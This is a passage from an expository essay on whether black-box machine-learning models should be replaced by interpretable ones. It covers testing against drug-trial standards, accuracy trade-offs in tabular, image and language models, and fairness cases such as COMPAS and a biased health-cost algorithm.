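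Whether a process is reliable depends on where it operates. Dragonflies find water by the polarized light it reflects, and this works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarizes light more strongly. They land in it and get stuck. Smart and colleagues warn that distribution shift can make a model unreliable in the same way, so anyone who relies on a model's record has to keep checking that the model still fits the people it serves.

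Smart and colleagues also distinguish being justified in believing an output from being morally justified in acting on it. The bank might have excellent grounds to believe that an applicant has a 31% chance of defaulting, but it would still have to decide whether that is a fair basis for refusal and what it owes the applicant if the prediction is wrong. They propose that organisations use human procedures alongside the model to settle these questions, since more accurate predictions cannot.

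Reliabilists disagree about what establishes reliability. London looks mainly to trial outcomes. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma look to the process, asking whether developers have verified the model, tested how well it performs under changed conditions, recorded its past successes and failures, and drawn on expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions sensible but vague. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, and Grote objects that a model slightly better than a poor predecessor would pass.

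### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

One objection to LeCun is that most models have not been through anything like a drug trial. Drug developers test in stages, assign patients at random, monitor them for harm and stop if they find it. Many model developers test only on old records, which can show how often predictions match what happened but not what will happen once doctors act on them. An article from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that people can live with drugs they don't understand because the approval process is so demanding, and that an AI system that cannot show its reasoning should therefore face rigorous testing too.

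Old records can also make a model look far better than it is. In Gulan's interview, Rudin describes a model whose developers claimed it could predict almost perfectly which embryos would implant. Many of the embryos in the data were easy cases that needed no AI. Suppose that 90 of 100 embryos are obviously unsuitable and the other ten are difficult. A model that gets all the easy ones right and guesses on the rest will be right about 95 times, but it won't help the doctor. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest x-rays with high accuracy. Many of these networks relied on text markers, the edges of the images or the position of the patient's shoulders.

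Readability is no substitute for proper testing either. Mayo recalls a model from Duke University and doubts that it would count as a black box. Doctors used it to choose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients before anyone had validated it, and its developers had left out data that didn't fit.

Even a good trial may show less about a model than about a drug. Grote notes that researchers often expect a drug's effects to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice if the participants were representative. A model's performance may not carry over to another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different patients. During development, one network detected diabetic eye disease better than eye specialists did, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

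Some supporters of medical AI doubt that it always needs randomized trials. David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on a pair of articles urging doctors to embrace AI, says in the University of Toronto article that most of these systems are diagnostic tests or predictive indices, and that the same kind of testing does not reasonably apply to them. He still wants developers to validate the systems and assess their impact. Those checks may be enough for a program that measures a tumour, if a radiologist can check the measurement. But anyone who takes this view cannot defend a black box by saying that it has met the standard for drugs.

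### What adequate testing would involve

For the comparison to be valid, developers would have to specify the decision a model is for and leave the model unchanged during testing. They would test it on records from places that supplied none of the training data, then run it alongside staff who could not see its output. If it did well, they would randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the model and compare patient outcomes. An independent committee would have the power to stop the trial if it was harming patients. The researchers would report results separately for different groups, and the hospital would keep checking the model's performance after adopting it.

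Some of this would work outside medicine. The bank could approve a small random share of the people it now refuses and see whether they repay. It would lose money on those who defaulted, but its test would then cover everyone who applies.

A Swedish trial called MASAI shows that researchers can test a black box by its results. In 2021 and 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a neural network first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The network also marked suspicious areas for them. With its help, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings.

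Finding more cancers is not necessarily better for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers found between screenings, which include those that screening missed. The results, published in early 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the network and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the new procedure was not appreciably worse by this measure, and nobody had to understand the network's calculations to learn this.

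The trial tested radiologists working with a network rather than a network alone. This matters because Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments about explainability in medicine finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. MASAI also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, so a hospital with different equipment would need its own checks. The main result came three years after the last women joined, by which time a developer who releases a new version every year would be selling software the trial had not covered. Regulators would have to decide which changes were large enough to require another trial.

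## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

A trial such as MASAI can show how well a black box works, but not whether an interpretable model would have worked as well. Nobody would have to choose between Hinton's two surgeons if an interpretable model always worked as well, but if one never did, every interpretability requirement would deprive some patients or borrowers of a correct decision.

### Interpretability as a constraint on training

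To get an interpretable model, the bank can restrict which models its training program may consider and add a charge for complexity to the average penalty that the program minimises. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the general form:

minimize over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here zᵢ is the record of borrower i, including whether they repaid, and F is the set of models to choose from. The constraint is a fixed limit, such as at most 20 lines. C sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a simpler model.

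Suppose the loss is the error rate and the penalty is the number of lines in a rule. The best five-line rule has an error rate of 13%, and the best nine-line rule has 12%. If C is 0.005, each line counts as half a percentage point of error. The five-line rule then scores 0.13 + 0.025 = 0.155 and the nine-line rule 0.12 + 0.045 = 0.165, so the program picks the shorter one. If C is 0.002, the scores are 0.140 and 0.138, and it picks the longer one.

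Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose finding the best model at every permitted level of complexity. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost at each level. They also show that counting terms is a crude measure of interpretability. In their toy example, the best formula for a child's age is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both inputs on a standardised scale. It has only two terms but seems to imply that heavier children are younger, when they tend to be older. The negative coefficient on weight makes sense only once height is taken into account. The accuracy lost to interpretability therefore depends on what a regulator or developer counts as interpretable.

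### Why accuracy can fall, stay level or rise

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, leave that decision open. They assume only that someone has sorted the possible models into interpretable and not interpretable without looking at the training data. They then ask what happens when a program may choose only from the first group. A model's expected error on new cases has two parts:

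error of the chosen model = lowest error of any model in the set + (error of the chosen model − that lowest error)

Removing models from the set can raise the first part, the approximation error, if the best model is among those removed, but can never lower it. The second part, the estimation error, is the loss from choosing badly on limited data. A program with few records may pick a model that fits them by coincidence, and a larger set contains more such models. Restricting the set can therefore reduce the estimation error.

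Invented figures for the bank show how approximation error and estimation error combine. Suppose the best possible network has an error rate of 10% and the best possible five-line rule has 12%. In each sum, the approximation error comes first and the estimation error second.

| Past loans in the training data | Neural network | Five-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 + 5 = 15% | 12 + 1 = 13% |
| 2,000 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5% | 12 + 0.5 = 12.5% |
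| 50,000 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5% | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1% |

With 500 loans the restriction improves accuracy, with 2,000 it makes no difference, and with 50,000 it costs 1.6 points.

In the table, estimation error halves each time the number of records quadruples, as in a standard result from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/m), where m is the number of records. The quantity d, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. Restricting the set never increases d. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a particular network's estimation error may be much lower. Dziugaite and colleagues add that if the larger set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m, which can remove the smaller set's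 advantage.

A requirement can also make training harder, because an accurate, readable rule can exist but be impractical to find. One example is a rule that approves applicants who meet every condition on at least one of three lists. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no program can reliably find a good rule of this form in a reasonable time as the number of facts grows. Each such rule can be rewritten as many three-part conditions that must all hold, and a program can learn that version efficiently. But that version may be unreadable, because 20 yes-or-no facts allow 64,000 possible three-part conditions.

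### When many models are about equally good

Several very different models often have almost the same error rate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class H whose error L is within a small margin ε of the error of the best model h*, or {h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}. Fazelpour (2024) explains in *Disciplining Deliberation* that an interpretability requirement reduces accuracy only if this set contains no interpretable model.

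Suppose the best model has an error rate of 20% and the margin is one point, so the limit is 21%. A decision tree with five leaves (end points) has an error rate of 20.8%, so it is in the set. On 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves a measured error rate of 20% by about 1.3 points, which is the standard error, √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000). The difference between the two models is only 0.8 points, so the test can't show that the tree is worse.

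Running both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to detect a gap of 0.8 points reliably. If exactly one of the models is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, the standard error of the gap is about one point. The bank would need more than 6,000 cases for the gap to be twice its standard error. The gap could still matter, since a lender with a million applicants would make 8,000 more errors with the tree. Someone therefore has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and one that suits a lender might be far too large for a hospital. Models with similar test scores can also behave differently in use.

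*Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2019 result by Lesia Semenova and colleagues, who showed that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model. Noisy data tend to make the set larger, because noise brings the models' error rates closer together. Suppose chance reverses the outcome for a share q of borrowers, for example when a reliable borrower falls ill and defaults. A model that would otherwise be wrong in a share e of cases is then wrong in q + e(1 − 2q). If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, error rates of 2% and 4% become 30.8% and 31.6%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, which puts the second model within a one-point margin of the first.

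If the noise is luck, the bank loses less by using the simpler model, because no model can predict outcomes that depend on luck. But if clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the simpler model is still two points worse at predicting what borrowers do, and the faulty records hide most of the difference.

### Comparisons on tables of data

Rudin and her co-authors write that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They apply this claim both to whole projects, such as the one on New York's electrical grid, and to tests on fixed data. For tables in which each column means something by itself, such as age or income, they write that most training algorithms produce about equally accurate models. They concede that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Limiting a model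 to five lines would therefore usually reduce its accuracy, even if a looser limit did not.

Older comparisons mostly support them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, the remaining gap may still matter. For example, if guessing has an error rate of 30% and the best model has 10%, a simple model that achieves 90% of the improvement has an error rate of 12%.

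Newer interpretable models are more flexible. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. They compared these with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs to find good settings for the models. Five of the alternatives were black boxes, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), and the others were decision trees and linear or logistic regression. Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, though black boxes could still be more accurate on some datasets.

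*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) is broader, with results from 143 papers on 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, as the theory of the two errors predicts, but their advantage narrowed over time.

The choice of interpretable model also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. Nine methods predicted a quantity on 137 of the datasets, and the other seven sorted cases into two classes on the remaining 79. They limited decision trees to six levels so that people could still read them.

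The explainable boosting machine, a later version of the additive model that Caruana's team trained on the pneumonia records, ranked first at predicting quantities. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and plain linear models did much worse. The explainable boosting machine also had a slight lead at sorting cases into classes, where most other methods were hard to tell apart. The rankings mostly held when the researchers made the test cases differ from the training cases.

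Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their results do not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. But they show that comparing a black box only with linear regression is likely to overstate that loss. They also found that a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to run as the ordinary method, but produced much smaller trees of similar accuracy.

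Averages over many tables can hide large losses on a few. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many trees. They used the F1 score, which rewards a model both for finding the members of a category and for not putting other cases in it. They averaged it over the categories, and a perfect score is 1. The results on four of their seven datasets were:

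| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phases of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The gap between logistic regression and XGBoost on credit risk is small enough to be due to chance, but neither interpretable model comes close on gestures. One reason for such failures, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models do poorly when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. For example, a missed payment might matter only for young, self-employed borrowers with large debts, which curves for single inputs and terms for pairs of inputs can't represent.

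Elhadri and colleagues propose a model that scores 0.634 on gestures and 0.878 on forest type, and they call it fully interpretable. It is a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum of learned features. A separate program then searches for a short rule to describe each feature, but it doesn't always find one, and the rules it finds may cover only some of the cases that activate the feature. A forest-type prediction uses 115 features on average, so following one would typically mean reading up to 115 rules, each a post-hoc explanation of part of the network.

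### Tabular foundation models

In 2021, Rudin and her co-authors wrote that neural networks generally have no advantage on data in tables. A newer kind of network, the tabular foundation model, has changed this. Developers train it in advance to make predictions from tables in general. The bank would give it the records of past loans along with a new application, and it would predict the outcome without further training.

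*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) reports results for 386 pairings of a benchmark and a dataset. The most accurate method was a foundation model called TabICLv2. Explainable boosting machines, which are interpretable, trailed it by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points across the four collections of datasets, or about 3.5 points on average. CatBoost, an older black box built from many trees, trailed it by about 2.4 points. The interpretable model was therefore only about one point less accurate than CatBoost, and the two were practically level in two of the four collections. Most of the gap between the interpretable model and TabICLv2 comes from recent progress in black boxes.

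The gap was larger when the models predicted quantities. On 119 datasets, TabICLv2's typical error was 48% of the spread in the outcomes, compared with 54% for CatBoost and 60% for the explainable boosting machine.

Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. According to the theory of the two errors, interpretable models should do well on such small tables, because a program choosing from a very large set of models is likely to choose badly when it has little data. The foundation model avoids much of this problem because it has already learned patterns from earlier training. So a shortage of data no longer favours simple models as reliably as it did.

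Poor settings might account for some of the 3.5 points. Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons in papers introducing a new method can favour that method, and they attribute the explainable boosting machine's worse result in one earlier comparison to settings that prevented it from using any pairs of inputs. Eisenberg and colleagues were also introducing a new method, but it was not TabICLv2, so they had little reason to favour TabICLv2.

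Their own method, TICL³, recovers most of the lost accuracy. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2 to find the 400 most similar training rows, then fits a weighted sum that approximates TabICLv2's predictions on those rows. That sum is the final prediction. The method trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points and beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 pairings.

An applicant could check the weighted sum and see how much each fact added to the score. The sum would be the calculation that produced the decision, unlike the bank's letter about its network. But the applicant could not see why the foundation model had picked those 400 borrowers, or why their cases led to those weights. A fact with a weight of zero can still affect the result by changing which borrowers the model picks. On ten of the datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues also tried a single weighted sum for everyone, which a person could read in full.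 It was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% with the local corrections.

These results count against the strong form of Rudin's claim. On tabular data, the best black box of 2026 is more accurate on average than the best models that people can read in full. A weaker form of the claim still holds, because the average accuracy gap is a few points and on many tables it is too small to detect. Rudin's stronger rule would still forbid black boxes in those cases, but a regulator would have to check each case.

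Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, doubt that even a real gap in accuracy always creates a dilemma. They call a choice a trade-off only if two goals conflict and neither option is clearly better. They argue that once developers specify where and why they will use a model, they can either find one that meets both goals or tell which option is better. A shop forecasting its sales would take the extra accuracy, while a bank that must give applicants its actual reasons would have to use a readable model. This may settle the choice, but the bank would still make more wrong decisions than it would with the black box.

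### Images

A short rule doesn't work for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A limit of five lines would exclude every good model, so the approximation error would be very large. For images, *Interpretable Machine Learning* therefore accepts networks that show some of their intermediate steps in a form people can inspect, even if people can't follow the whole calculation. Some of these networks compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples, so a doctor could see which earlier scan the network had matched with a suspicious area.

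Rudin and her co-authors write that such networks gain substantial interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. They cite six papers, some of them their own. Even if the accuracy figures hold, the comparison is between a black box and a network that is only partly interpretable. The doctor can see the two matching areas but not how the network calculated their similarity, and that calculation could depend on a shortcut such as the brightness of the scan.

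Dziugaite and colleagues describe an even weaker standard, under which a panel of people could look at the regions that most affect a network's output and count the network as interpretable if those regions seemed sensible. Many of the most accurate networks might pass, so the requirement would barely reduce accuracy. It would also achieve little, because two very different answers can depend on the same region, as Rudin's example of the husky and the flute shows. Rudin's claim is therefore plausible for images only if "interpretable" is a weaker requirement for them than for tabular data.

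### Language models

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that process a text piece by piece and repeatedly move information between the pieces. A single neuron in a transformer may respond to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make transformers easier to interpret by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

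The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron is active at any opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. To check such circuits, the researchers froze everything outside them at its average value, and the models could still do the tasks, but performance fell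 sharply when they froze only the circuits.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. It did, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

This is much closer to full readability than matching parts of images, but Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A developer with a fixed budget who wanted a sparse model would have to accept a far less capable one.

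The team also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Even in the small models, a researcher needed about a day to work out each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, so better methods may reduce the loss of ability that comes with making a model readable. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

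*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports progress on readability rather than on size. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The ordinary models included Pythia-70m, which has only about 70 million weights.

Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with connections that translate between them. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This method might eventually help researchers analyse a few important behaviours, such as deception, in the most capable models. But the model that people used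 would still be a black box. A law that allowed only interpretable language models would exclude every model now in wide use, and nobody has yet built an interpretable model that could replace them.

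## Whether an interpretable model is a less biased one

If interpretable models treated people more fairly, as many people expect, that might justify losing a few points of accuracy. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness.

But seeing a bias does not remove it. Suppose the bank's five-line rule included a line that refused everyone from one district. Anyone who read the rule would notice that line, but until the bank deleted it, the rule would be as biased as a network that had learned the same pattern. Deleting the line might not help much, because a retrained rule could include a stricter line about account age that refused many of the same people. In line with Krishnan's argument, the bank can also detect the bias from its refusal figures without reading the model.

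### Why a simple rule can be worse for a disadvantaged group

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that when a model is made readable in one common way, there is always another rule that is more accurate and more favourable to a disadvantaged group. They imagine a college, lender or employer that ranks applicants and accepts them from the top. Each applicant has a list of features x, such as whether their essay is strong, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives each applicant's true value, which depends only on the features, so f(x, A) = f(x, D).

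Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that produce a high value. If μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, the condition is:

if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D)

In other words, the ratio of A to D rises with every step up in true value.

The college simplifies f by sorting applicants into cells using only some of their features and giving everyone in a cell the cell's average true value. The end points of a short decision tree are cells of this kind. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a ranking by the mean true value of the people admitted, which they call efficiency, and by the share of admitted people who come from D, which they call equity.

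Their example is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 applicants have high test scores, ten from group A and ten from group D. Eight of those in A and four of those in D have strong essays. An applicant's true value is 1 with a strong essay and 0.5 without, and the college has 12 places.

| How the college ranks the 20 applicants | Mean true value of those admitted | Places that go to D |
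|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays, so all are equal | 0.80 | 6 on average |
| Puts D's strong essays first, with all others equal | 0.83 | 7 on average |
| Ignores essays but uses group | 0.87 | 2 on average |
| Uses true value | 1.00 | 4 |

If the college ignores essays, it in effect draws 12 names at random from a pool with an average value of 16/20 = 0.80. If it first admits D's four strong writers, it fills the other eight places from 16 people with an average value of 0.75. The mean is then (4 + 8 × 0.75)/12 = 0.83, and D gets four places plus an average of three more, so both measures improve.

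By the first theorem, every simple rule that puts applicants of different true value in the same cell can be improved in this way. Some other rule does at least as well on both measures however many people the college admits, and better on both for some number of places. The proof works by moving applicants up or down the ranking. In a cell that ignores group, the best applicants, who include members of D, have a true value above the cell's average. If the college takes some of them out and ranks them at their true value, they move up, which raises both measures. If a cell contains more types of applicant from A than from D, the college can instead take out the weakest members of A and move them down. The hardest case is a rule that already keeps the groups in separate cells. The disadvantage condition then guarantees that some member of A ranks above a member of D with identical features,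 and the college can improve both measures by moving one or both of them towards their true value.

The second theorem concerns the incentive to use group membership. In the example, applicants from A have an average value of 0.9 and those from D an average of 0.7. A college that ignores essays and cares only about mean value would therefore do better to admit everyone from A first. That raises the mean to 0.87 and leaves D with two places. If the college read the essays, it would learn nothing more about an applicant's value from their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the same incentive arises whenever a rule ignores group and averages over people of different value. The disadvantage condition makes A's average higher than D's within every such cell, so splitting the cell by group moves A up and D down.

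Knowing an applicant's group can even be more useful than knowing a feature that affects the applicant's value. Suppose an applicant has a value of 1 if they have at least two of three qualifications and 0 otherwise, and that each qualification is held independently by 90% of people in group A and 10% in group D. The groups are the same size, and the college admits half of all applicants. If the college can check only one qualification and admits everyone who has it, the mean value of those admitted is 0.91. If it checks only group and admits everyone in A, the mean is 0.97, although group has no effect on anyone's value.

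Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew after such laws took effect. Employers who could no longer see a record may have relied more on race.

### How far the theorems reach

In the essay example, ranking by true score gives the highest possible mean but only four places to D, two fewer than ignoring essays. The rule that improves both measures is a different one. An accurate neural network would approximate the true score, so a college that replaced its simple rule with such a network would admit fewer people from D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example. They say the idea that simpler rules are fairer is misleading because a third rule can beat the simple one on both measures, but they do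 not claim that the most accurate rule will.

The improved rule also treats equally good essays differently, since a strong writer from D is certain of a place and one from A has a 50% chance. No rule that ignores group could improve both measures here. Only a third of the strong writers come from D, against three quarters of the other applicants, so admitting more strong writers without regard to group means admitting fewer people from D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions often openly consider some kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up. Where the law forbids using the group, though, institutions may not be allowed to adopt the better rule.

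For rules that ignore group, the proof of the first theorem doesn't require D to be disadvantaged. The college could instead put A's strong writers first, which would raise the mean value to 0.89 and cut D's places to about 3.3. A coarse rule can therefore be refined to favour either group while improving accuracy. This doesn't show that simplicity took places away from D, and in this example it did not. Simplicity did harm D's four strong writers, whose chance of admission is 60% when the college ignores essays and 100% when it uses true value.

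The theorems also cover only simplification by averaging. A credit scorecard adds up weighted facts and can give almost every applicant a different score, and Caruana's additive models do much the same with curves. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models. The theorems also require D to be disadvantaged at every level of value, not just on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where the average value is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D, but D has the higher average both among applicants with one important feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.05 against 0.047). If a college used only that feature, adding group membership would help D.

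The most demanding assumption is that someone knows the true value and that this value is fair. A real college has only a measure of it, such as later grades, and that measure may favour A. The college also has to estimate each cell's average from limited records, which can make a simpler rule the better choice.

*SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a later theorem that extends the first result to classifiers and other statistical measures of fairness. But it also describes an experiment that varied the number of features a classifier could use and found no general pattern. The effect on bias depended on how closely group membership, the other features and the outcome were correlated in each dataset.

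### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The measure that a model treats as the true value may be the source of its bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm, of a type that affected millions of people, which American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

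The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its users treated that as a measure of need. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. For example, of two patients with the same four chronic conditions, one might cost $10,000 next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, $7,000. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will select only the first patient. No test against cost would reveal a problem, because the model's predictions have no error by that measure. Obermeyer and colleagues note that, by some measures of predictive accuracy, cost had looked like an effective stand-in for health.

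The researchers found the bias by comparing patients' scores with how ill the patients were. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that the inquiry would have been appreciably easier if the researchers could have seen how the algorithm produced its scores. This is plausible up to a point, since a readable model might have shown heavy reliance on past spending, and a reader who knew about unequal access to care could then have suspected the bias. But a five-line rule trained to predict cost would have had the same bias, and every line might have looked sensible. The rule would not have shown that equally ill patients cost different amounts. To learn that, and how many patients were missing out, the researchers needed a separate measure of illness that they could compare by race.

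The case also shows a problem with relying on testing. A good test must measure an outcome that people care about, but a developer who has trained a model on a convenient substitute will probably test it on the same substitute.

### COMPAS and a rule of four lines

COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants tended to score higher than white defendants of the same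 age, sex and criminal history. The company that makes COMPAS disputed the conclusion, using a different definition of fairness.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, think ProPublica's regression was wrong and blame secrecy for the mistake. ProPublica had assumed that a defendant's score falls by the same amount with each year of age, and the company's documentation gave a formula that also assumed this. If the formula were right, the lowest scores at each age should lie along a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues plotted them and found a bend. The lowest score fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a regression that modelled age incorrectly could attribute part of the effect of age to race.

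They then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and trained several models to predict what remained of the score. Adding race to the inputs reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This is still a hypothesis, because only the company can check it. If the formula were published, anyone could see whether race is an input and how the score uses age.

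Other researchers showed that a court does not need a secret formula to predict this well. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* presents a program that searches for the most accurate short rule and proves that no better one exists, given a fixed charge for each extra line. On records of 6,907 people from Broward County, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that it typically produced this list:

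1. Aged 18 to 20 and male: will reoffend.
2. Otherwise, aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences: will reoffend.
3. Otherwise, more than three prior offences: will reoffend.
4. Otherwise: will not reoffend.

Across ten test sets, lists like this were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither is very accurate, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right about 54% of the time.

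The program could have used race as an input, but none of the best lists did. The list still had much the same racial gaps in its errors as COMPAS. In these records, Black defendants were younger and had an average of 4.4 prior crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Given such differences, a rule that ignores race can produce these gaps. Suppose, for example, that a rule labels everyone with more than three prior offences as high-risk, and that 60% of those people and 30% of everyone else reoffend, regardless of race.

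| | Group 1 (1,000 people) | Group 2 (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Labelled low-risk | 500, of whom 150 reoffend | 750, of whom 225 reoffend |
| High-risk label among those who do not reoffend | 200 of 550 (36%) | 100 of 625 (16%) |
| Low-risk label among those who reoffend | 150 of 450 (33%) | 225 of 375 (60%) |

A high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, which a defender of the rule could call fair. But people in group 1 who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive that label, which ProPublica would call biased. Reading the rule does not settle which measure matters. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This shows how easily such gaps arise, but they may still be harmful.

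Reading the list does allow a more specific argument. A defendant's lawyer can see that the list counts prior offences and can object that an 18-year-old man with a clean record should not count as a likely reoffender. COMPAS's questionnaire includes questions about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage and whether a parent was ever in jail, but nobody outside the company knows how much the answers affect the score. Secrecy also harms individuals. Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole after a miscalculation, could point to the wrong entry on his form but, as Rudin and colleagues explain, could not show that it had changed his score.

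Reading even the four-line list would not reveal one possible bias. The data classify someone as reoffending if they face a new charge within two years. If police charge people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others for the same conduct, people there will have more prior offences on record and will also appear to reoffend more. The list would then predict charges accurately but offending badly, just as the health-care algorithm predicted cost. A reader would need evidence about policing to discover this, whether the model was the list or a black box.

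### Removing a bias from a readable model

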